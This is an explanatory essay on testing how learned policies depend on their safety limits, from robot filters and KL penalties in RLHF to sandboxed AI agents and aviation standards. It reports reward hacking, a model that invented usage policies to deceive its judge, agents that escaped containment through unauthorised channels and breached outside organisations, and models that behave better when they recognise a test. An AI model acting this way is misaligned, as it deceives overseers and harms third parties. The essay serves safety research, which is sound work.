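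Both results hold only if the deployed filter is the one the policy trained with. If engineers replace it with another valid filter, the machine remains safe, but the policy may perform worse because it adapted to the old one. If the new filter is late, is switched off or has incorrect information about the road, neither safety nor performance is guaranteed. Even a careful experiment can change the filter slightly between training and testing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter correct one step at a time in training but plan its corrections over two steps in the tests, because this reduced chattering.

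Keeping the filter without any penalty is reasonable when the filter is more trustworthy than any policy could be. One example is a robot arm in a factory cell with accurate sensors, a good model and a filter that stops the arm if the filter itself fails. Running a policy without its filter makes sense when the machine can't support one, as Yang and colleagues say of their humanoid, or when the filter was too strict and occasional violations do little harm. Without the filter, the safety argument depends on tests of the policy alone.

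For many machines, it is better to train the policy as if it would lose its filter and then leave the filter on. In the robot simulation by Yang and colleagues, if the filter failed on 1% of runs, the policy trained with only the filter would fail in about 1.8% of all runs, and the one also trained with the barrier reward would fail in about 1.1%. Running the second policy without a filter would raise its failure rate to 7.3%. The barrier reward did not measurably reduce success while the filter worked: the success rate was 99.0% with the reward and 98.8% without it. These estimates assume that the filter fails at random. If fog blinds both the filter and the policy, the filter will fail on the runs where the policy is most likely to fail without it.

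## Language models and AI agents under weaker limits

The robots in the last section learned to keep away from obstacles because engineers added a safety term to the reward. Developers of language models often add a term too, but theirs penalises the model for changing much from its starting version, whether or not the change is dangerous.

Developers need the limit because of how they reward the model. The model first learns to write by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then shifts it towards responses that people prefer. People can't judge millions of responses, so developers collect a smaller number of human comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would choose. The language model is the policy, and the reward model's score is its reward. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).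 The reward model makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy for exploiting them. This exploitation is called reward hacking.

### A penalty for changing

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the starting model, π the policy in training and *U*(*y*) the reward model's score for response *y*, training maximises

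$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the starting model gives a certain response once in a thousand times, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, from the starting model. Most RLHF implementations penalize this divergence, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty's weight, β, plays the same role as the multiplier in a CMDP. The multiplier's value at the optimum is the shadow price. Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the target a threshold.

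Because the penalty acts only during training, experiments on it compare policies from separate training runs, or one policy at different stages of training.

The policy that maximises the penalised score has a simple form. It gives each response with a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(*U*(*y*)/β). Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and a nonsensical one 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5. The best policies are then:

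| Weight β | Ordinary | Good | Nonsensical | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.69 | −0.90 |

With a weight of 2, the policy improves on the starting model. At 1 that improvement is lost, and at 0.5 the policy writes mostly nonsense. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would approve of each change.

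### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in GPT-3-generation language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the true value of each response, and human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained a policy on the scores of one of the smaller models and scored its responses with the gold model.

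The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants *a* and *b* that they fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*), which is e times as far. Since *d* is a square root, the policy loses its whole improvement when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, provided the fit holds that far. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the policy could move further before it got worse.

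Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect from the sudden shifts with capability that Pan and colleagues found in other tasks. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner on the same curve, so it worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

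If it holds, the penalty works much like a brake. A policy that stops near the peak is good because it stopped there, and if a developer weakens the penalty and keeps training, the policy will continue along the curve. The developer could instead drop the penalty and stop training at the right moment, but finding that moment requires a measure of true value, which the reward model doesn't supply. The experiment used the gold model for this, which was itself only a substitute for human judgement.

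### Rare errors and large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some kinds of error in the reward model, no penalty is strong enough to guarantee that reward hacking is prevented, even though a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the response's true value and *X* is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether *X* is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

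Suppose the starting model produces an error of at least *x* with probability 1/*x*³. Errors of 1,000 or more then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of its responses raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Errors of a million or more are a billion times rarer, but a policy that produces them in only one of every 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. By producing rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise its score by any amount while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all its responses are those of the starting model, so its true value hardly improves.

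If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same method would not work, because producing an error of 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if *V* and *X* are independent and both light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weight goes to zero. Under those conditions, a developer should loosen the limit.

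Gao's gold scores fell, so at least one of the conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues think it was independence. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large errors on middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling responses, so choosing responses by score stops improving quality at a true value of about 1, even if the errors average zero.

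They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored tens of thousands of random sequences and ordinary model responses, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for high-scoring sequences and found none that a policy could exploit for much gain. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a rare error large enough to exploit may still exist.

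More recent work has not found the problem in ordinary reward models either. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a different divergence penalty as a remedy, but it makes the rewards heavy-tailed artificially because widely used reward models often look light-tailed. The theorem is still a good reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof of safety, but it is weak evidence that reward hacking in current models comes from heavy tails.

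A KL limit can be too loose to prevent hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty bounds how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees a small chance of hacking only if the starting model rarely hacks and the allowed divergence is also small. If the starting model hacks in 0.1% of its responses, a policy within a divergence of 0.01 can hack in at most about 0.8% of responses, but a policy within a divergence of 1 can reach 22%.

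### Similar actions, different places

A robot or a traffic controller acts many times in a row, so small changes in each action can add up. Suppose a van's starting policy has a 0.01% chance each minute of driving into a disused yard, where the van then stays for the rest of its eight-hour day. On average, the van spends about 2% of its time in the yard. If training raises the chance to 1% a minute, that share rises to 79%, even though the policy behaves as before in 99% of its decisions on the road and in all of its decisions in the yard.

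Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose to penalise changes in the occupancy measure, the policy's pattern of visits. Their theory starts from a proxy reward that has a correlation of *r* with the true reward under a starting policy. If *G* is the policy's gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far its occupancy measure has moved, the gain in true reward is at least

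$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. For *r* = 0.8, *G* = 1 and χ² = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The χ² divergence also punishes visits to unusual places more heavily than KL does, because it grows with the ratio of new visits to old ones, where KL grows only with its logarithm. To use the bound, a designer has to estimate *r*, which takes some knowledge of the true reward.

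They tested the idea on three simulated control tasks from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. The traffic task is the motorway merge described above. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the glucose task, the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The starting policies imitate a standard model of human driving, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and a conventional insulin controller.

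Their appendix reports the true reward at many penalty weights, so it shows what happened when a penalty got gradually weaker. The table gives medians of five training runs for the ordinary KL penalty on actions. The full weights are 0.00025 for traffic, 0.03 for the pandemic and 0.015 for glucose, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
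|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | −2.3 | −12.3 | −73 |
| Full weight | −1.3 | −12.3 | −84 |
| 40% of full weight | −45.7 | −12.3 | −155 |
| 20% | −50.0 | −12.3 | −270 |
| 10% | −55.1 | −23.5 | −460 |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |

In the traffic task, the full weight gave the best result of all the KL weights on actions, and the next lower weight gave a policy whose true reward was 34 times as bad. The glucose policy got steadily worse as the weight fell. In the pandemic task, the median hardly moved until the weight fell to a tenth. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.14 at full weight and 9.3 at 40%, so at least one run had gone badly wrong by 40%.

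These results are the closest in this literature to a test that loosens a limit gradually and measures harm separately, but they give no general rule for how harm grows. A developer who had tried only the glucose task would have expected a warning before any collapse, but the traffic results show none. The weights are fairly far apart, so the table can't show how sharp the change in the traffic task was.

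Penalising visits with χ² worked better. At each method's best weight, it raised the true reward to −1.15 thousand in traffic, −11.2 in the pandemic task and −48 thousand for glucose. The best KL penalty on actions barely improved on the starting policy in the pandemic task and did not improve on it for glucose. Laidlaw and colleagues chose these weights by looking at the true reward, which a designer in the field usually can't do. The visit penalty also stops working when it is too weak. In the traffic task, halving its best weight left the median almost unchanged but raised the standard deviation between runs from 0.06 to 30, and quartering it lowered the median to −54.

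For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a small language model in this setting, and at the KL penalty's best weight, one of five runs hacked its reward model. That run's responses won only 12% of head-to-head comparisons with the starting model's, while the median run's won 51.5%. They expect penalties on visits and penalties on actions to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because the model's words then affect what it sees next.

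### Training without the brake

In 2025 and 2026, many developers weakened or removed the KL penalty, usually for tasks where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models that reason at length before answering, omits the penalty. *DAPO* argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason, so the restriction isn't necessary. The system's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is also no learned reward model to exploit.

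Removing the penalty makes sense for increasing the reward, but the penalty also protects abilities and habits that the reward does not measure. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without it on models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on a reasoning benchmark at most stages of training, but it did consistently worse on general benchmarks and progressed less steadily. The paper attributes this to forgetting. A habit of refusing dangerous requests could disappear in the same way, and a reward for correct answers would not reveal the loss.

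*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty on divergence from the reference model, both for stability and to prevent the policy from fitting misleading reward signals. It also finds that over a long run the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows, so the reference model is replaced from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. This keeps learning going but loosens the limit, because each reset sets the measured divergence back to zero and the policy can eventually move any distance from where it began.

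Rewards that come from a model's judgement are riskier. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the score it gave kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Undesirable patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the policies' private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. To counter this, the researchers had another language model read the responses during training and write new penalties for the undesirable patterns it found, which allowed training to continue for longer.

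A KL penalty might not have been enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with newer models. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge, and smaller models trained on its ratings judged the policies during training. When these smaller judges gave a rating immediately, the policies' scores rose while the gold judge's ratings fell, at every penalty weight tried from 0 to 0.1. A heavier penalty might have prevented this, since a weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward and a large enough weight would stop the policy from changing at all.

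Judges that reasoned before rating only seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge rated the resulting policies very highly because they had learned to deceive it. The model trained from Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare its refusal appropriate. It beat a much stronger model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark that used a different judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues would have counted this as a success if they had looked only at the ratings. The problem with the three-action controller also arises in evaluation, because the measure of harm can itself be a proxy that the policy exploits.

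A heavier KL penalty can make a policy worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little penalty made the policy hack less than its starting model. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mixture of honest and dishonest solutions, so it helps only if training would otherwise have led to a worse mixture.

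In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with a different limit. They noticed that when a small model began to exploit its judge in a maths task, the reward became very sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. Their method penalises that sensitivity, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. They acknowledge that they haven't shown it prevents a policy from settling on a mistake the reward model makes consistently, where there is no narrow peak to avoid.

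### Agents outside their bounds

An AI agent built on a language model works through many steps by itself, running programs and using other software. Most of the limits on it are in its environment. Developers may run it on an isolated computer, cut off its internet access and withhold passwords. They can also add classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or responses while the agent is running.

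In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its summary, OpenAI writes that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

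The agents apparently had no aim beyond the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, leaving the permitted area looked likely to produce a better result than staying inside it, so the containment was a binding limit and the agents behaved much like a tempting policy.

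Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such an incident. It disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed similar behaviour in planned trials with internet access on and classifiers off. Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 trials.

These events show that the models could produce the harmful behaviour without being retrained. When the limits were weak enough and the task rewarded it, the agents took actions their developers had not authorised, some against real organisations. A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do such a thing.

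An incident can't show how much safety the intended limits supply, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with those limits in place. The institute's trials need the same comparison. The models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 trials, or 8%, and if the trials were independent, the underlying rate probably lies between about 4% and 14%. If the same models had taken such actions in none of 122 trials under the intended limits, that would suggest the limits prevent nearly all of them, whereas a count of nine would suggest the limits make almost no difference. Because the trials had internet access on and classifiers off together, the total also can't show which of the two mattered more. The total doesn't measure harm either, because "unsanctioned" covers trivial actions as well as dangerous ones.

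The incidents provide even less evidence about the effect of loosening a limit slightly. An agent that attacks outside systems after its containment fails might behave well with one extra permission, or it might use that permission to get the next one. The traffic and glucose results show that harm can grow in either way, and a total containment failure looks the same in both cases.

Another difference from the robot experiments is that the agents at OpenAI weakened their containment themselves, by finding flaws in it. In the spacecraft docking experiments, only Hamilton and colleagues could switch the filter off. The strength of a limit like OpenAI's depends partly on the policy's ability, so a sandbox that holds one model may be a much looser limit for the next, even if no engineer has changed a setting.

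The earlier events at OpenAI may be more useful than the breach for judging how the agents behave near a limit. The company's technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, according to OpenAI's report, agents used shared software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Such records, like a log of a filter's interventions, can reveal that a policy is pushing against its limit while its outward behavior still looks safe. They need careful reading, since an agent may also probe a boundary by accident or because its task is badly written.

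## How to test a policy, and what the result means for deployment

A log can show that a policy keeps pushing against its limit, but not how much harm would follow if the limit gave way. A laboratory can measure that by weakening the limit on purpose in a simulator. The on/off comparison that Hamilton and colleagues used is a good start, but it leaves out small changes and delays. For a van with a governor set at 80 km/h, a fuller test could go as follows:

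1. Write down the limit, its setting, where it acts and what it measures. The governor measures wheel speed and cuts the fuel at 80. (If a limit acts only during training, go straight to step 8, because a frozen policy can't respond to it.)
2. Choose a measure of harm that is separate from the constrained cost. The cost might be the time the van spends above 80, and the harm its collisions and the speed of each impact. Take the harm from the simulator's true state, since the governor's own sensor may be wrong.
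3. Freeze the policy and run it at the normal setting. At every step, log the action the policy proposes and the action the van carries out. The share of steps on which they differ is the intervention rate.
4. Loosen the limit by 2%, 5%, 10% and 25%, then switch it off. Let the governor go on calculating after it has lost control of the fuel, so that the log still shows which actions it would have changed.
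5. Restore the normal setting and make the governor react 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second late. Delay only the governor, not the policy's own sensors or commands.
6. Remove the delay and switch the governor off for 0.1, 0.5 and 2 seconds at a time.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for policies from at least ten random seeds, and report each policy separately.
8. Retrain under the looser limit and measure the harm again.

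### Getting useful runs

Every setting should use the same starting positions, traffic and random disturbances. When Hamilton and colleagues reran other researchers' code, they found that some studies had made unfair comparisons by giving only the safe agents easier starting conditions or tuning only the new method. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Using identical conditions also saves work. If the governor never intervenes during a run at 80 km/h, the same run at 88 km/h will go the same way. The laboratory therefore needs to repeat only the runs in which the governor intervened. If those are 3% of the runs, loosening the governor or switching it off can't raise the failure rate across the full set of runs by more than 3 percentage points. The shortcut doesn't work for a policy that takes the setting as an input, or for a late filter, which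 may intervene by mistake.

Randomly timed outages make poor tests when the governor rarely intervenes. Suppose it has to act for only one second of a ten-minute run. A one-second outage at a random moment overlaps with that second in about one run in 300, so 1,000 runs would contain only about three useful ones. If each outage instead starts when the governor is about to intervene, every run with an intervention is useful. The results then describe outages at the worst moment, and the laboratory has to estimate separately how often those would happen.

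The effect of a 10% step also depends on the limit. Raising a van's speed limit from 80 to 88 km/h, for example, allows it 21% more kinetic energy. The steps should cover the errors that the limit is likely to have in use, such as a speed governor that reads too low after someone fits larger tyres. An AI agent's access to files and websites isn't measured in percentages, so a laboratory can loosen it one permission at a time: first reading another folder, then writing to it, then visiting a simulated website. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test with reduced safeguards, so an outer limit has to hold throughout.

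The laboratory can check the test itself with two reference drivers. One is a policy known to depend on the governor, like the full-throttle van's. If it drives the whole route at 88 without a collision, the route is too easy to reveal dependence. The other is a cautious conventional controller that never reaches 80. If it also crashes more often after the change, the change has made driving harder in general, and the laboratory can't attribute the tested policy's extra crashes to dependence on the governor.

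Policies that train for another million steps under a looser limit may change because of the extra training rather than the looser limit, so a second group should get the same extra training under the old limit. Each retrained policy then needs its own test, because even the algorithm that Tangri and Calliess designed to keep violations rare doesn't guarantee that an update will produce a policy within the limit.

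### Two policies compared

Suppose a company has to choose between policies P and Q for its vans. Their true failure rates, which the company doesn't know, are as follows:

| Policy | Failures at the set limit | Failures with the limit 10% looser |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Q | 0.1% | 9% |

In 1,000 runs of each policy at the set limit, the company should expect two failures from P and one from Q. These numbers are too small to tell the policies apart. Q would have fewer failures in about 61% of such comparisons, the two would tie in 21%, and P would have fewer in 18%. The company would need about 23,500 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

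With the limit 10% looser, 200 runs are enough. The company should expect one failure from P and 18 from Q, and the chance that Q fails no more often than P is less than one in 100,000. So the ordinary test would miss the large difference between the policies, and any difference it did detect would favour Q.

Tangri and Calliess show that an estimate based on counting violations becomes unstable when violations are rare. For Q at the set limit, the standard error after 1,000 runs is as large as the failure rate. At the looser limit, the standard error is less than a quarter of the failure rate after only 200 runs.

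The looser test doesn't prove that Q is the worse choice, because as long as the governor works exactly as set, Q fails half as often as P. The company also needs to know how often the governor will be out of adjustment. If *x* is the share of runs in which it is 10% too loose, the two policies are equally safe when

$$0.1(1-x)+9x=0.2(1-x)+0.5x,$$

which gives *x* = 1.2%. P is better if the governor is that far out on more than about one run in 85. A company with a few hundred vans and a yearly inspection may well not know whether its governors do better than that.

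P and Q are also single policies, so a company that plans to retrain every month needs to test its training method as well. Suppose one seed in ten leads to a policy like Q. A test of three seeds would miss the problem 73% of the time, and a test of ten would miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 seeds to bring the chance below 5%. Running the same few policies more times doesn't lower these chances.

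### When nothing fails

A test often ends without any failures, especially at the set limit. Q would get through 1,000 runs without failing 37% of the time. If a policy's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn},$$

which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if there are no failures in *n* runs, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support a claim of less than 0.3%, and 200 support a claim of less than 1.5%. To claim a rate of less than one in 10,000, a laboratory needs 30,000 runs without a failure.

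The same calculation gives a bound of about 4.7/*n* after one failure. If P fails once in its 200 runs at the looser limit, the company can claim only that P's failure rate there is below 2.4%, although the true rate is 0.5%. So those 200 runs are enough to reject Q but not to approve P. With 2,000 runs and ten failures, the bound would be about 0.85%.

These bounds apply only to the setting that the laboratory tested. If Q passed 1,000 runs at 80 km/h, the bound of 0.3% would be correct for that speed but would give no information about the 9% at 88 km/h. The runs also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand runs on one dry road provide little evidence about vans that will drive in snow. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a laboratory that wants the bounds for all thirteen of the van's settings to hold at once with 95% confidence should use 5.6/*n*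 instead of 3/*n*.

### Reading the results

The shape of the results matters as well as the totals. The table assumes that harm includes the severity of each failure.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stays flat and the filter rarely intervenes | The policy keeps itself safe in the tested conditions | Retrain under the looser limit before assuming the same of later versions |
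| Harm stays flat but the filter often intervenes | The actions that the filter blocks do no harm in this test | Look for conditions where they would, or consider a less strict filter |
| Harm rises gradually | The policy works close to its limit | Use the slope to choose a safety margin |
| Harm jumps between two settings | The looser setting allows a much more harmful action | Test the settings in between and keep well below the jump |
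| Harm rises only with delays or outages | The policy needs the filter at particular moments | Make the filter faster or have it act earlier |
| Harm appears only after retraining | The old policy never learned to use the extra freedom, but the reward favours doing so | Keep the policy frozen, or correct the reward before it learns again |

Testing at two settings can't show whether Q's failure rate rises gradually or jumps. If Q fails in about 4% of runs when the limit is 5% looser, at 84 km/h, the rise is fairly gradual, and even a small error in the governor is dangerous. If the rate is still 0.1% at 84 km/h, the jump lies somewhere between 84 and 88 km/h, and a company that can keep its governors accurate to within 2% might reasonably use Q.

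When harm appears only after retraining, the frozen policy may be safe to use under the looser limit. The danger is a routine software update that retrains the policy, perhaps months later, when nobody remembers the change to the limit. The company should therefore store the test result with the training settings as well as in the report on the current policy.

### How the test can mislead

Some alarms will be false. Testing ten policies at twelve altered settings gives 120 comparisons with the normal setting. Even if the changes had no effect, about six comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. The laboratory should repeat any alarming result with fresh runs before acting on it. The simulator can also cause false alarms. If its tyre model is based on measurements at up to 80 km/h, a skid at 100 km/h may be due more to the model than to the policy.

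Testing one fault at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s has a filter that brakes 29 metres from the wall. If the filter is 10% too loose, it brakes at 26.1 metres and the car stops in time. If the filter is instead 0.2 seconds late, the car travels 4 metres further before braking, which leaves exactly the 25 metres it needs. With both faults, it has only 22.1 metres left and hits the wall at 6.8 m/s.

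A full grid of the van's settings, including the normal ones, would have 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. The laboratory can at least test the worst realistic loosening, delay and outage in pairs and then all three together, which adds only four settings. It should also look for faults with a common cause, such as a computer short of power, which may slow the filter and interrupt it at the same time.

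Short tests can also make a policy look safer than it is. A policy with a 0.01% chance of failure in each minute fails in 0.1% of ten-minute tests but in 4.7% of eight-hour shifts. Longer runs may also cause different kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It concluded that evaluations should match the range of tasks and the length of runs in real use.

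Language models are harder to test because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, a true failure rate of 10% will look like 1%. A thousand runs without a failure would include only 100 in which the model didn't recognise the test, so the rule of three would give a bound of 3% rather than 0.3%, and the laboratory may not know which 100 they were. A small network that steers a van doesn't understand that it is being tested, but it can still respond to any difference between the simulator and the road, such as unnaturally clean sensor readings.

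### Running the policy in use

If the test shows that a policy depends on its limit, a company can still use the policy, but the limit is then a safety-critical part. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers this arrangement in aviation. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft whose software, such as a learned autopilot, has not gone through the usual aerospace design checks. The monitor, the switch and the backup controller have to meet a level of assurance that reflects how dangerous a failure would be, but the autopilot does not. ASTM also gives the example of a ground-collision system like the one that saved the F-16, where the pilot takes the autopilot's place as the part without assurance.

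ASTM distinguishes the threshold at which the filter steps in from the outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the filter has failed, whatever the policy did. The gap between the threshold and the bounds must be wide enough to allow for delay, and ASTM requires the designer to quantify all of that delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

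This rule is useful for AI agents too. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a system that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but someone has to give that command first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aimed in August to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. Under those rules, about an hour could pass between the first concern and the stop, and the 35 seconds would be only about 1% of it. A laboratory that simulates this limit should test a delay of an hour.

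The company also has to test again whenever the limit, the policy or the conditions of use change. ASTM treats policy updates more leniently. It claims that runtime filters let engineers upgrade the software behind the filter after certification with minimal new approval work. That makes sense while the filter works, because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. But if the company has also argued that a half-second outage would be harmless because P drives cautiously, that argument no longer holds once an update replaces P with Q.

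During use, the intervention rate can give early warning of problems. If a fleet normally has about 20 interventions a day, a day with 40 would almost never happen by chance, although bad weather could explain it. A day with none should worry the operator just as much, because the filter is more likely to have stopped working than the policy is to have suddenly improved. The operator can check the filter by regularly sending it a command it should reject, with the actuators disconnected. Frequent false alarms make the intervention rate harder to interpret, and ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

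Monitoring an AI agent takes extra computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

If the filter fails, a policy that depends on it has to stop. A van can pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so engineers have to choose the safe state beforehand. The machine must be able to reach that state without the failed filter, and without the policy if the policy is unsafe alone. ASTM requires designers to make sure the system detects and handles failures of its safety components. It recommends, but does not require, that the backup controller report when it can't provide a safe command.

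Finally, the company should claim no more than it tested. Safety engineers call the conditions a claim covers the operational design domain. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds that one must also draw a boundary around the system itself. If the boundary contains both P and its governor, the claim covers only the two together. A modest claim for P might read: "On dry roads, with the governor between 80 and 88 km/h and at most 0.2 seconds late, the van collided in fewer than 1% of simulated runs." Even that claim would require testing the looser limit and the delay together.

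ASTM has a similar rule. A designer works out where the monitor can detect danger and where a backup controller can recover from it, and the system may operate only where both are possible. If a drone's monitor works at up to 60 km/h but its backup controller can recover only from speeds up to 50 km/h, the drone must stay below 50 km/h.

### Aviation rules and AI safety cases

ASTM's mandatory rules are almost entirely about the limit, and none requires a test of the autopilot with the filter loosened or switched off. A policy like the full-throttle van's could therefore comply, as long as the filter held it within bounds. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers avoid using a filter to make up for a poorly designed function. The standard gives no test for this, and the on/off comparison would be an obvious one to use.

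OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) puts more weight on the policy. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

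According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the first line of defence in the guidelines is to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, with containment and monitoring added on top. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which a run must stop. They should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alert. An automatic pause would remove the 30 minutes in which staff check the alert, which is half of the one-hour delay in the August rules.

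The guidelines recommend attacking the sandbox with models from the training run, to find gaps before the finished model does. This tests the limit well because a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next. It doesn't show how the model would behave if the sandbox failed during ordinary work. To test that, a developer would have to deliberately open a gap in the sandbox, with a second sandbox around it, then give the model normal tasks and count how often it goes through the gap.

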